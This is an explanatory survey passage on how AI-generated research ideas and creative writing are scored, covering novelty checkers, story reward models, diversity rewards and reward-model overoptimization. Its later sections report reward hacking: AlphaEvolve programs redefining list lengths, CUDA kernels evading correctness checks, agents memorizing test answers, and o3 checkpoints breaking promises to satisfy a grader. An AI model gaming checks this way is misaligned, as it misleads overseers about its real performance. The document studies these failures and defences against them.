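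Ideas that are already in print avoid this disagreement, because a scorer that calls them new is wrong. While building the IdeaReward benchmark, Xin and colleagues took 50 papers from January to October 2025 and rewrote them as anonymous proposals. They gave these to four scorers and counted a novelty score of at least 0.6 out of 1 as a verdict of "novel". One scorer was GPT-5.5 without any search. The other three could look up earlier work, and the original papers were available to all of them:

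- InnoEval, which searches the web, found the original paper for 14% of the ideas.
- ARIS, which also searches the web, found it for 48%. It called 42% of the ideas novel, the lowest share of the four.
- Intern-Atlas, which searches a map of connected papers, found it for 80%. It called every idea novel.

A retrieval-based checker has to find the earlier paper and then recognize that the idea is already in it, and these results separate the two steps. InnoEval mostly failed to find the paper. Intern-Atlas usually found it but still failed to label the idea as old, so a better search engine would not have fixed its verdicts. ARIS rejected 58% of the ideas but found the source of only 48%, so it rejected at least 10% of the ideas for some other reason. It might be equally strict with ideas that really are new, but this test can't measure that because it contains no new ideas.

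### Checking one claim at a time

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake. They disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. A good checker should reject each of these 380 proposals when the original paper is in its collection and accept it when the paper has been removed. They also generated ideas from older papers and kept 400 that contained a contribution researchers later published. A good checker should accept these too, because nobody had published that contribution at the time.

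| Checker | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected after the original was removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The first checker caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so it would have looked perfect if tested only on published ideas. ScholarEval, at its default setting, accepted every idea.

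The team's own method, ClaimNov, uses a language model to split a proposal into one to four claims about its problem, method, resources or results. For each claim, the system retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, and a model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete coverage). The system converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving each match half the weight of the one above it.

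Suppose a proposal claims that rotated copies help with tilted handwriting, and the three closest earlier claims get levels 5, 3 and 1. These levels become scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 1.75 = 0.71, so the claim's novelty is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A stronger model then reads all the claims and their matches and decides whether to reject the proposal.

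When that model was given the eight nearest abstracts instead of the list, it rejected 11.8% of later-published ideas, up from 1.5%. Rejecting a proposal whenever one central claim was already known raised the share to 56.8%. Most good research reuses something, so a checker needs to identify the old parts and still judge the idea as a whole. When the researchers added a known contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91 of them and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

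ClaimNov's advantage over CoI-Agent on whole proposals is not statistically clear, though its final verdict costs about a quarter as much. The test also made searching easy, because each disguised paper's original was in a collection of at most 20 papers. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts.

A small study by Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, also suggests that novelty is easier to judge against a narrower set of papers. Three PhD students and a language model rated 20 ideas using RINoBench's scale. The model's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.68 when the question was whether an idea went beyond the eight papers used to generate it, and at 0.50 when the comparison included papers from a web search.

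Subtle overlaps remain hard to detect even in a small collection of papers. Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on 160 real submissions, each paired with 20 earlier papers. A reviewer had named one of the 20 as the origin of a contribution presented as new. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in 21% of cases, while choosing the paper with the closest embedding to the whole proposal found it in 37%.

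## How are stories and other creative work scored?

The accuracy of a creative scorer is only how often it agrees with a particular group of people, and the figure may differ for another group. Nobody can prove a reader wrong for preferring one poem to another, in the way they can prove a novelty checker wrong by pointing to an earlier paper it missed.

Disagreement among readers also limits how accurate a scorer can be. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, a scorer that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with at most 60% of them. Close votes also don't show how strongly readers felt. According to a forum post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, readers who took a *New York Times* quiz split 50/50 between an excerpt from the novel *Blood Meridian* and Claude Opus 4.5's version of it. A scorer trained on the totals can't learn whether most readers found the choice difficult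 or whether half strongly preferred one text and half the other.

### Learning from readers' votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. A story's votes also depend on its length and on how long it has been online, so the researchers paired stories under strict rules:

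- Both stories have at least 10 upvotes and 50 words.
- The winner's lead is at least 25% of its own votes.
- The winner appeared later, so it had less time to collect votes.
- Across the whole dataset, winners are longer than losers as often as they are shorter. Before this correction, 65% of winners were longer.

A story with 40 upvotes beats an earlier one with 25, but the pair is excluded if the 40-vote story was posted first. This rule and a correction for length mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and at 70% on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction. It did better on the final set of 43,827 pairs.

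The training stories date from before 2023 and the 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

| Scorer | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model (8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Reward model that answers "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Reward model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 58% |

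Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. The reward model has learned the preferences of one forum's users, on a website whose users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

To test whether that taste carries over to machine-written stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each, and 46 British and American crowd-workers compared them. The workers preferred the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

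This test should have been easy because it compared the two extremes of 64 stories. Under the bell-curve model that converts pairwise accuracy into expected gains, the result corresponds to only about 52% accuracy on random pairs. The stories may have been very similar, or the crowd-workers' tastes may have differed from those of Reddit users and from one another's.

### Newer reward models for stories

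Researchers still use LitBench. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on people's written critiques and includes LitBench among its seven tests. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses LitBench's prompts to compare story generators.

Its most direct successor is the larger dataset in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The scorer must pick the best story in each of 1,133 test sets of four, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing scorers with 66.3%, while one general reward model, InternLM2-20B-Reward, got only 21.3%. The paper's own model, StoryReward, reached 75.0% when built on Qwen3 but 61.4% when built on Llama 3.1 with the same data, a larger gap than the Qwen3 version's lead over GPT-4o.

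StoryReward was trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. About 6,000 pairs compare human stories by their popularity on Douban, a Chinese website. In another 30,000, a language model rewrote a human story to make it worse, for example by changing the ending. About 10,000 compare two machine-written continuations, one of them guided by the human original. A language model chose the winner in the remaining half or so.

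Four language models also influenced the test by ranking the machine-written stories. People then checked the rankings or, where the models strongly disagreed, ranked the stories themselves. This gives an advantage to a scorer whose preferences match the models'. A best-of-16 test provides more independent evidence because people ranked all 16 candidates for each of about 100 premises. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the worse story less than 30% of the time.

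*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, tests whether scorers can pick the better of two texts when neither has obvious errors. Eleven trained annotators rated machine-written texts in English and Chinese for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs with a clear winner and no large difference in length. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 language-model judges averaged 53.9%. The reward-model average is uncertain because two of the four models have almost identical English results in all eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

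The same work reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before they answer, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the two other reasoning models scored 57% and 63% in English. Since reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, it isn't clear that reasoning explains the one good result.

Prompted judges also have their own preferences. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues had six language models choose from 200 possible story requirements. The models consistently prioritized style over events, characters and setting, even when prompted for creativity.

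### Rewarding variety along with quality

GRPO gives every copy of a good poem the full reward, just as it does with repeated research ideas. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed this with a method called Darling. A trained classifier decides whether two outputs say essentially the same thing, and each output in a group of n gets a diversity score:

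diversity = (number of other outputs that differ from it) / (n − 1)

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a generator writes three near-identical poems about the sea, each with a quality of 0.9, and one poem about a bus queue with a quality of 0.8. Each advantage below is a poem's reward minus the group's average, because Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| | Each sea poem | Bus-queue poem |
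|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Advantage from quality alone | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| Diversity | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Quality × diversity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Advantage with Darling | −0.125 | +0.375 |

A reward based only on quality would train the generator to write more sea poems. Darling favors the bus-queue poem instead, and would do so at any quality above 0.30. In a small group, a poem that differs from the others can score higher even if it has a large defect.

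Multiplying the two scores also requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. If all four poems had a quality of −0.9, the sea poems would get −0.3 and the bus-queue poem −0.9, so the repetitive poems would score higher. Adding the scores avoids this problem, but the developer must then choose how to weight them. In Li and colleagues' comparison, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

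They trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary chatbot requests, with an existing reward model supplying the quality score.

| Model | Win rate on general requests | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
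| 70B, quality only | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, Darling | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

Training on quality alone reduced the small model's variety by more than half, while Darling preserved all of the variety and improved the quality scores. Those scores came from language models, so the results don't show that readers would like the writing better. The count of distinct answers also relies on a classifier similar to the one used in the reward.

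The large gain required both adding the diversity score and dropping the division by the spread. Adding the diversity score alone raised the small model's distinct answers only from 2.08 to 3.35, and dropping the division alone raised them to 2.28.

Measuring diversity by wording worked less well. When the researchers rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the small model produced 3.59 distinct answers per prompt. On mathematics problems, models earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

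### Learning more from unusual examples

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The creative version multiplies each pair's training loss by a weight:

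loss = −w × log sigmoid(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer))

w = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

The changes are relative to the model before DPO, and β controls how strongly they affect the loss. The four scores describe only the preferred answer and run from 0 to 1. The developer sets a, b, c and d. Diversity is the answer's average distance in meaning from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty compares the range of meanings among the answer's words with the range in those other answers. Surprise measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and quality comes from a general reward model.

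Suppose the four poems are all preferred answers in the training data. The sea poems are 0.1 apart from one another and 0.7 from the bus-queue poem, so each sea poem has a diversity of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.3. The bus-queue poem has a diversity of 0.7.

| Weight based on | Each sea poem | Bus-queue poem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Diversity + quality | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

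Unlike Darling, this method never trains the model against writing the sea poems. It only gives each one less weight, and the three together still outweigh the unusual poem. Adding quality to the weight shrinks the unusual poem's advantage over each sea poem, which may help explain why the output of Ismayilzada and colleagues' models became less novel, diverse or surprising when quality was included.

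The training pairs come from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, and at least two raters scored every answer. One entry in the published dataset, *MuCE Pref* from CNCL-Penn-State, asks for an original solution to a problem facing Becky, a student who works part-time at a pizzeria. The preferred answer scored 34 for originality on a scale from 10 to 50, and the rejected answer scored 24.

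In blind comparisons, people judged the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than GPT-4o and a model trained with plain DPO. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse. All 320 comparisons used one sentence-completion task, and each of the 20 pairs of models was compared only about 16 times, so the gap between the two versions may be chance. The researchers also noticed that their models wrote more unsafe or toxic answers, even when not asked to.

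Rewarding surprise also risks producing text that doesn't make sense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tried two ways of making a small model's stories less predictable, and both often produced broken stories. A reward for surprise therefore needs an independent check for coherence.

### Filling a grid with poems

A search can also produce variety without changing the generator's weights. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied MAP-Elites, the grid method that AlphaEvolve borrows from, to creative writing. Simple code can measure a program's length but not how mysterious a poem is, so the researchers used a language model to rate each text and assign it to a cell in the grid.

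For poetry, the grid had five genres, including haiku and hymn, and five tones, including happy and dark. GPT-4 rewrote a poem from the grid in a different genre and tone, then rated the new poem from 1 to 10. It also classified the new poem's genre and tone, which determined the poem's cell in the grid.

The researchers added up the best rating in each of the 25 cells, for a maximum of 250. After 200 poems, the search scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems generated independently. If every filled cell held a poem rated 8, the search would have filled about 16 cells and the independent poems 9 or 10. Asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time, without building on earlier poems, did as well as the best version of the search. So when someone already knows which kinds of poem they want, asking for them directly may be enough.

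For short stories and opinion pieces, the researchers used a different language model, fine-tuned to give feedback, to rate and categorize the texts. They and some colleagues also judged a selection of the texts blind. The model's category matched a person's 83% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The model's quality ratings were less reliable at the very top of the scale, where the search may have found phrasing that the model rated highly but people did not.

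The grid preserves variety only along the axes someone has chosen. When the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories had little about how the two characters interacted. The researchers suggested letting a language model propose the axes.

Later methods separate the two jobs. Darling and SPOD, the correction for families of research ideas, use a learned model to group outputs during training and get the quality score from elsewhere. For images, *CREward* (2025) replaces an expensive vision-language judge with a small reward model that scores three types of creativity separately and also gives an overall score.

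### One pooled judge or one for each expert?

The scorers described so far produce the same score for everyone. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized scoring on 307 product ideas that language models had developed from patents. Experts in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry gave 3,109 scores on six criteria.

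The experts often disagreed, even though they had the same written definitions for every score. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the language-processing experts, α was 0.48 for market size and 0.33 for innovativeness, but −0.03 for technical validity and −0.23 for whether customers need the product.

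Hirota and colleagues then gave language models up to nine scored examples in the prompt, without training the models. A personal judge received examples from the expert whose scores it predicted, and a pooled judge received examples from other experts. The table shows the share of ideas in an expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half, which would be about 50% if the judge guessed.

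| Criterion | Pooled judge | Personal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Customer need | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% |

Personal judges did much better than pooled judges on technical validity and market size, but much worse on innovativeness. Pooling may have worked better there because the experts' standards were more alike, with an α of 0.33 in language processing and 0.46 in materials chemistry. The test is also somewhat unfair to pooling, because a company's pooled judge would normally learn from the target expert as well as the others. Even the personal judges were far from accurate. With GPT-5 mini, their agreement with the experts ranged from −0.12 to 0.40 across the six criteria.

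One idea was to customize the screens of medical-record software for different hospital staff. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because they considered it a known use. The personal judge also gave it 2, while the pooled judge gave it 4, describing it as "plausible but not obvious". The two judges described the idea similarly but applied different standards for innovativeness.

### What averaging removes

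If one expert always scores a point lower than another, averaging their scores does little harm, because they still rank the ideas the same way. It does more harm when people want different things. Suppose ten readers rate two stories out of 10:

| | Five readers | The other five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story X | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Story Y | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A scorer trained on average ratings prefers story Y to story X, even though some readers love X. A generator trained on that scorer learns to write stories like Y for everyone. Giving X to the readers who love it and Y to the others would raise the average rating to 8.5.

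*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that a pooled score can hide strong disagreement between readers. Two language models played readers with different tastes and compared texts of similar length from the same two generators. One generator won 54 of 55 comparisons with the first reader and 5 of 49 with the second. Pooling the results would give it a 57% win rate, which looks like a slight general advantage. Simulated readers probably differ more sharply than real ones.

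Real readers differ too. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each chose between 100 pairs of short literary passages and agreed very little. Reward models trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy after 90 examples and about 70% after 15. A model trained on majority votes predicted the majority's choice 67.7% of the time, no better than a language model given none of the data. These results show that individual tastes are consistent enough to learn, but the accuracy figures concern different targets, so they don't directly measure how much better a personal model would serve a reader.

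### The case for averaging

Not every disagreement reflects taste. A reader may be tired, skim the ending or misunderstand the question, and averaging cancels much of this noise. A standard formula from psychology, due to Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when two people's ratings have a correlation of r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Votes from many readers can contain a stable signal even when any two readers often disagree. If the correlation between two readers' scores is only r = 0.2, the average of ten such readers has a reliability of 2 / 2.8 = 0.71, so a second group of ten would produce a fairly similar ranking.

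Fein and colleagues argue that creative tastes converge, citing studies in which expert writers largely agreed in their rankings of poetry and prose, and the similar reading lists of university writing courses. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found "extremely high" agreement about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. It also includes a contrary case from 1975, when a publisher rejected a retyped copy of Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a National Book Award winner, submitted under a pseudonym.

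Averaging raters' scores is also practical. A publisher has to make one decision about a manuscript before knowing who will buy it, and a new reader has no history to learn from. A scorer built for one person would also reproduce that person's mistakes and prejudices. But developers can go too far in removing disagreement. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained only on answers whose raters fully agreed on the creativity score, and acknowledge that this may hide genuine differences between raters.

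*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's judgements and found two clusters, one mostly of general readers and the other mostly of literary critics and experts. Using a separate scorer for each cluster, based on its readers' average judgements, would preserve the difference between the groups while still removing much of the noise.

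## What happens when the search exploits errors in its scorer?

A scorer that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the idea it ranks first. When there are many candidates, the highest score usually reflects both the idea's quality and an error in its favour.

Suppose the digit-reading laboratory generates programs whose true accuracies average 91%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. It tests each program on a small set of images, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how good a candidate with a given score really is, assuming that quality and errors are independent and normally distributed:

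expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

The variances are 2² = 4 and 1.5² = 2.25, so the fraction is 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64. A program that scores 96% is 5 points above average, so its expected true accuracy is 91 + 5 × 0.64 = 94.2%. Testing more programs raises the winning score and widens the gap between that score and the winning program's true accuracy.

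With errors of this kind, the winner's true quality still improves as the search grows. A larger search can make it worse when a few candidates have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose there is no random error, but one program in 1,000 exploits a bug that makes the scorer report 100%. That program guesses, so it reads only 10% of digits correctly.

| Programs tested | Average winning score | Chance that the winner exploits the bug | Winner's average true accuracy |
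|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.1% | 1% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 10% | 87.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 63% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

A laboratory that tracks only the winning score will see steady progress even when the search is exploiting errors in the scorer. An evolutionary search can run into this problem sooner, because once an exploit enters the database, later programs build on it.

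### When more search lowers true quality

Gao and colleagues use the term overoptimization for pushing a score so far that the true objective suffers. To measure it in chatbots, they needed far more verdicts than people could affordably supply, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then optimized answers against a smaller model's score, the proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the true score well:

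best-of-N selection: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the generator's original outputs and the optimized ones. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1) / N. The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 candidates, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

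Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimization. A penalty for moving away from the original generator worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

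A larger test from September 2026 examined how much the training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified model of the problem:

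gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the search may use, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Either the search or the data sets the limit, and once the data does, searching harder can't raise it.

Collecting more data raises this limit slowly. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge on about 37 times as many pairs as Xin and colleagues used for IdeaReward. According to the formula, an increase of that size would raise the limit by only 16% if p were 1, and by 40% if p were 0.001. These figures are rough guides at best, since both overoptimization experiments used chatbot answers and replaced human verdicts with a model's.

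### Loopholes in code

Errors in a programmed scorer are usually loopholes, where the code accepts something its author didn't foresee. Language models are good at finding them because they can rewrite any part of a program they control. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One of them reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A scorer that reads the length of such a list gets whatever number the program sets. Another user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

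Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report two different problems with AlphaEvolve in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they used it to evolve probes that read a language model's internal state to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, testing about 2,500 designs. A probe's error depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the team believes a large early improvement came from lucky starts. The evolved probes also improved less on test data than on the scores used during the search.

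The second problem, a true exploit, arose in a companion search for prompts that could get past a model's safeguards. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the scorer counted a missing response as a success. The team fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

The leak of future text in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT task came from changes to the model's attention mechanism, which controls what text the model can use. This happened several times during early development, and it let the model score well by seeing the text it was supposed to predict. Improving the attention mechanism is a reasonable research idea, so the idea's description alone might not have revealed the leak.

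In the best-known case, Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found the speedups were false. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI then acknowledged the problem, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes similar tricks in a widely used set of kernel tasks, including programs that contain a new kernel but never run it.

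### How common is reward hacking?

To estimate how often systems exploit scoring errors, researchers compare the score a system can see with a hidden one. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested three leading models in five agent configurations. The visible score improved without real improvement in 73.8% of kernel optimizations and 46.8% of optimizations on a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

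*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but none did as well on the hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

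Both studies define reward hacking broadly. One agent in SpecBench wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests, which is clearly an exploit. But when an agent's features work separately and fail together, the agent may just have written poor code. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how much visible scores overstate performance than of how often models cheat.

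### Learned scorers and reward-seeking

Generators exploit a learned scorer through the text they write. Goel and colleagues' generator produced overlong plans, and Kale and colleagues' generator invented results. A judge that looks for a gap in earlier research could likewise reward a proposal for claiming one, even if none exists. Salimi and colleagues made their debate judge strict to discourage such habits.

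Fixing one of these biases may not be enough, because a generator that can't raise its score by writing more can still raise it by sounding more certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a correction for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Selection alone favours outputs the scorer overrates, even if the generator doesn't know that a scorer exists. A capable model may also learn to work out what its scorer rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model that pursues reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to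 make the reward conflict with the developers' intent.

The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as articles and memos, and trained two copies of each version on them. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

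| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader's supposed wishes far more closely, even when they conflicted with those of its developers. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, developers or European law. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

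These results come from an unfinished version of an older model, and the tests involved coding rather than research ideas. If the same thing happens in an idea generator, a developer can't expect to remove it by adding more varied training problems, because working out what the grader scores highly would earn reward on those too. A good score would also be less informative, because the generator might write quite differently for a scientist than for the scorer.

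### Protecting and attacking the scorer

The simplest defence is to keep the evaluation code out of the generator's reach. Si and colleagues put the validation code for their mathematics task in a separate file that the automated system could not open or change. On nanoGPT, they fixed the evaluation settings and made the trained model predict one token at a time, so that later tokens could not leak.

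Preventing a search from modifying its scorer doesn't fix errors in the scorer's logic. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, yet its users often encountered exploits. The program with the redefined list exploited its scorer without changing it, by returning something the scorer processed incorrectly. Developers can add checks for known tricks, as *Kevin* (2025) did after its kernel-writing model learned to copy the reference solution, but these checks don't cover new tricks.

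Finding loopholes before the search starts wastes less time than discovering them days later. In AlphaEvolve's interface, an agent reviews the experiment for known weaknesses before a short trial run. Users found the review helpful, but exploits remained common, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* acknowledges that there is limited evidence that its tools are effective.

A more aggressive approach is to attack the scorer on purpose. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. They propose a loop in which one agent looks for exploits and another repairs the scorer. This can find unfamiliar loopholes, but a long search may still find others that the attacking agent missed.

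### Inspecting the winners

Another defence is to check programs after scoring them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) does this in Vesper, an evolutionary system in which a second agent reads each scored program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. The search can't build on programs the second agent rejects. The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, giving every condition the same number of tokens and running each twice.

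| Model | Inspection | Programs per run | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When the agents could also look up earlier attempts, the stronger model's rejection rate rose to 16.6%, while the weaker model's stayed at zero. SpecBench found the opposite, with larger gaps for weaker models. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. SpecBench counts every failure on the hidden tests, including those caused by poor programming, while Vesper's inspector looks for programs that exploit the scorer, and these take some skill to write.

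Inspection did not lead to better packings. Without it, some programs from the stronger model received scores above 10 billion, but the researchers excluded these afterwards by ignoring any score above 3, and the best remaining program was as good as the best found with inspection. Inspection also used tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. The problem may be too easy to show a benefit, since nearly every condition came close to the best known score. Its range of plausible scores is also well known. On a new problem, nobody may know where to set the limit, and an exploit that raised the score only modestly would pass it anyway.

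Self-criticism also produces mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* had agents review their own work at random moments or after suspicious jumps in the score. This reduced hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems and increased hacking in some settings.

### Hidden tests and repeated measurement

A system can also use hidden tests to choose which candidates to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each version of the agent works towards visible scores, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the agent's solutions do better on hidden data. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

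On kernel tasks not used for selection, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. This is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for honesty, but the figures come from a single run. A parallel run that selected agents by their visible scores would show how much of the decline came from hiding the scores.

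A hidden test loses some of its value each time researchers use it to pick a winner, because the top scorer among 100 agents is probably also one of the luckiest. Srikanth and colleagues therefore checked the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the engineers' version.

Repeated measurement reduces the effect of luck on a score. Kramár and colleagues' scorer trained each probe from several random starting points. In the digit-reading example, averaging four independent measurements cuts the error variance from 2.25 to 0.56. A program that scores 96% would then have an expected true accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 94.2% if the score came from one measurement. Repetition doesn't help against a program that misreports the length of a list, because the program does so every time. Kramár and colleagues also recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that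 the search isn't optimizing, so that a gap between those measures and the optimized score shows up early.

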